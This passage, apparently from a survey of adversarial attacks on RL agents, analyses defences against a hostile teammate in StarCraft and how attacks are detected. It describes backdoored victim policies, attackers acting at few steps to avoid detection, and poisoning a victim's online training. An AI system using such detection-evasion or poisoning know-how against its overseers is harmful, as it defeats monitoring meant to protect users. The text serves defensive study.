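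$$\frac{0.25\times0.8}{0.25\times0.8 + 0.75\times0.2} \approx 57\%$$

and a second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 84%. In practice, an agent does not know how its teammates choose their actions, so it cannot do this calculation. Li and colleagues train a network to estimate the types instead, using simulated games in which the correct answer is known.

They prove that this game has an equilibrium when there are finitely many states and actions. They also prove that, given unlimited time, agents that use their beliefs do at least as well against the worst adversary as agents that rely only on the initial probabilities. This holds because the beliefs eventually converge on the true types. But a real battle may end long before the beliefs converge, and a patient adversary could behave normally until betrayal would do the most harm.

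Li and colleagues' training algorithm also updates the adversary faster than the victims. They prove that it converges under certain technical conditions, but a guarantee for a finite number of training games without restrictive assumptions remains an open problem.

They tested the method in a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft II battle of four marines against three. After freezing the trained team, they trained new adversaries to take over each member in turn, with five random seeds. The team came close to the highest possible reward in all three environments and did about as well as a team that knew which member was hostile. Without an attack, it performed about as well as agents with no defence.

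The StarCraft battle is a good choice because the loyal marines still face equal numbers when one marine turns hostile. In one game against a team trained with an older method, the adversary walked away from the fight and two teammates followed, leaving the last marine to face three enemies. Agents trained with Li and colleagues' method kept concentrating their fire, and healthy marines shielded wounded ones.

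Li and colleagues assumed in both training and testing that at most one team member would be hostile, so these results cover a threat that the team had prepared for. They say that extending the work to several hostile members is straightforward, but they did not test it. Two hostile members might easily mislead agents that have learned to look for one.

### Detecting an attack and updating the victim

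A developer could also watch for attacks while the victim is in use. An opponent writhing on the ground seems easy to spot, but attackers can make their adversaries less conspicuous. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker that controlled its agent at 20% of steps changed the victim's usual observations much less than one with full control and the same win rate.

They also prove that the total change in how often play visits each state is at most $2\gamma\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. The largest possible change on this scale is 2, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is informative only if the attacker controls about one step in 100 or fewer. The proof therefore doesn't show that the 20% attacker is hard to detect. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

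*PolicyGuard* (2026) tries to identify attacks at individual time steps. It scores each step by the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. The tests include You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, but the victims in these tests contain a backdoor. Someone has tampered with their training so that a particular sequence of moves by the opponent switches them to a hidden, harmful policy. An ordinary adversarial policy exploits mistakes that the victim learned by itself, so there may be no comparably sharp switch to detect.

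The test data also contained equal numbers of steps from normal and backdoored policies, whereas real attacks are probably rare. If one match in 100 involved an attack, and a detector caught 95% of attacks but also flagged 5% of normal matches, only about one in six of its alarms would be real.

An alarm is useful only if the victim can respond safely. The runner in You Shall Not Pass could ignore its opponent's position, which defeats the adversary but makes the runner worse against a normal blocker. A self-driving car can't ignore the car in front of it, and slowing down may be what the attacker wants.

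The developer can also retrain the victim on the matches it lost. PATROL's threat model allows this, but only after many losses. A game company may be able to accept those losses, but the operator of a self-driving car cannot wait for a series of crashes. If the victim learns automatically from its recent opponents, an attacker can influence its training by choosing how to play against it.
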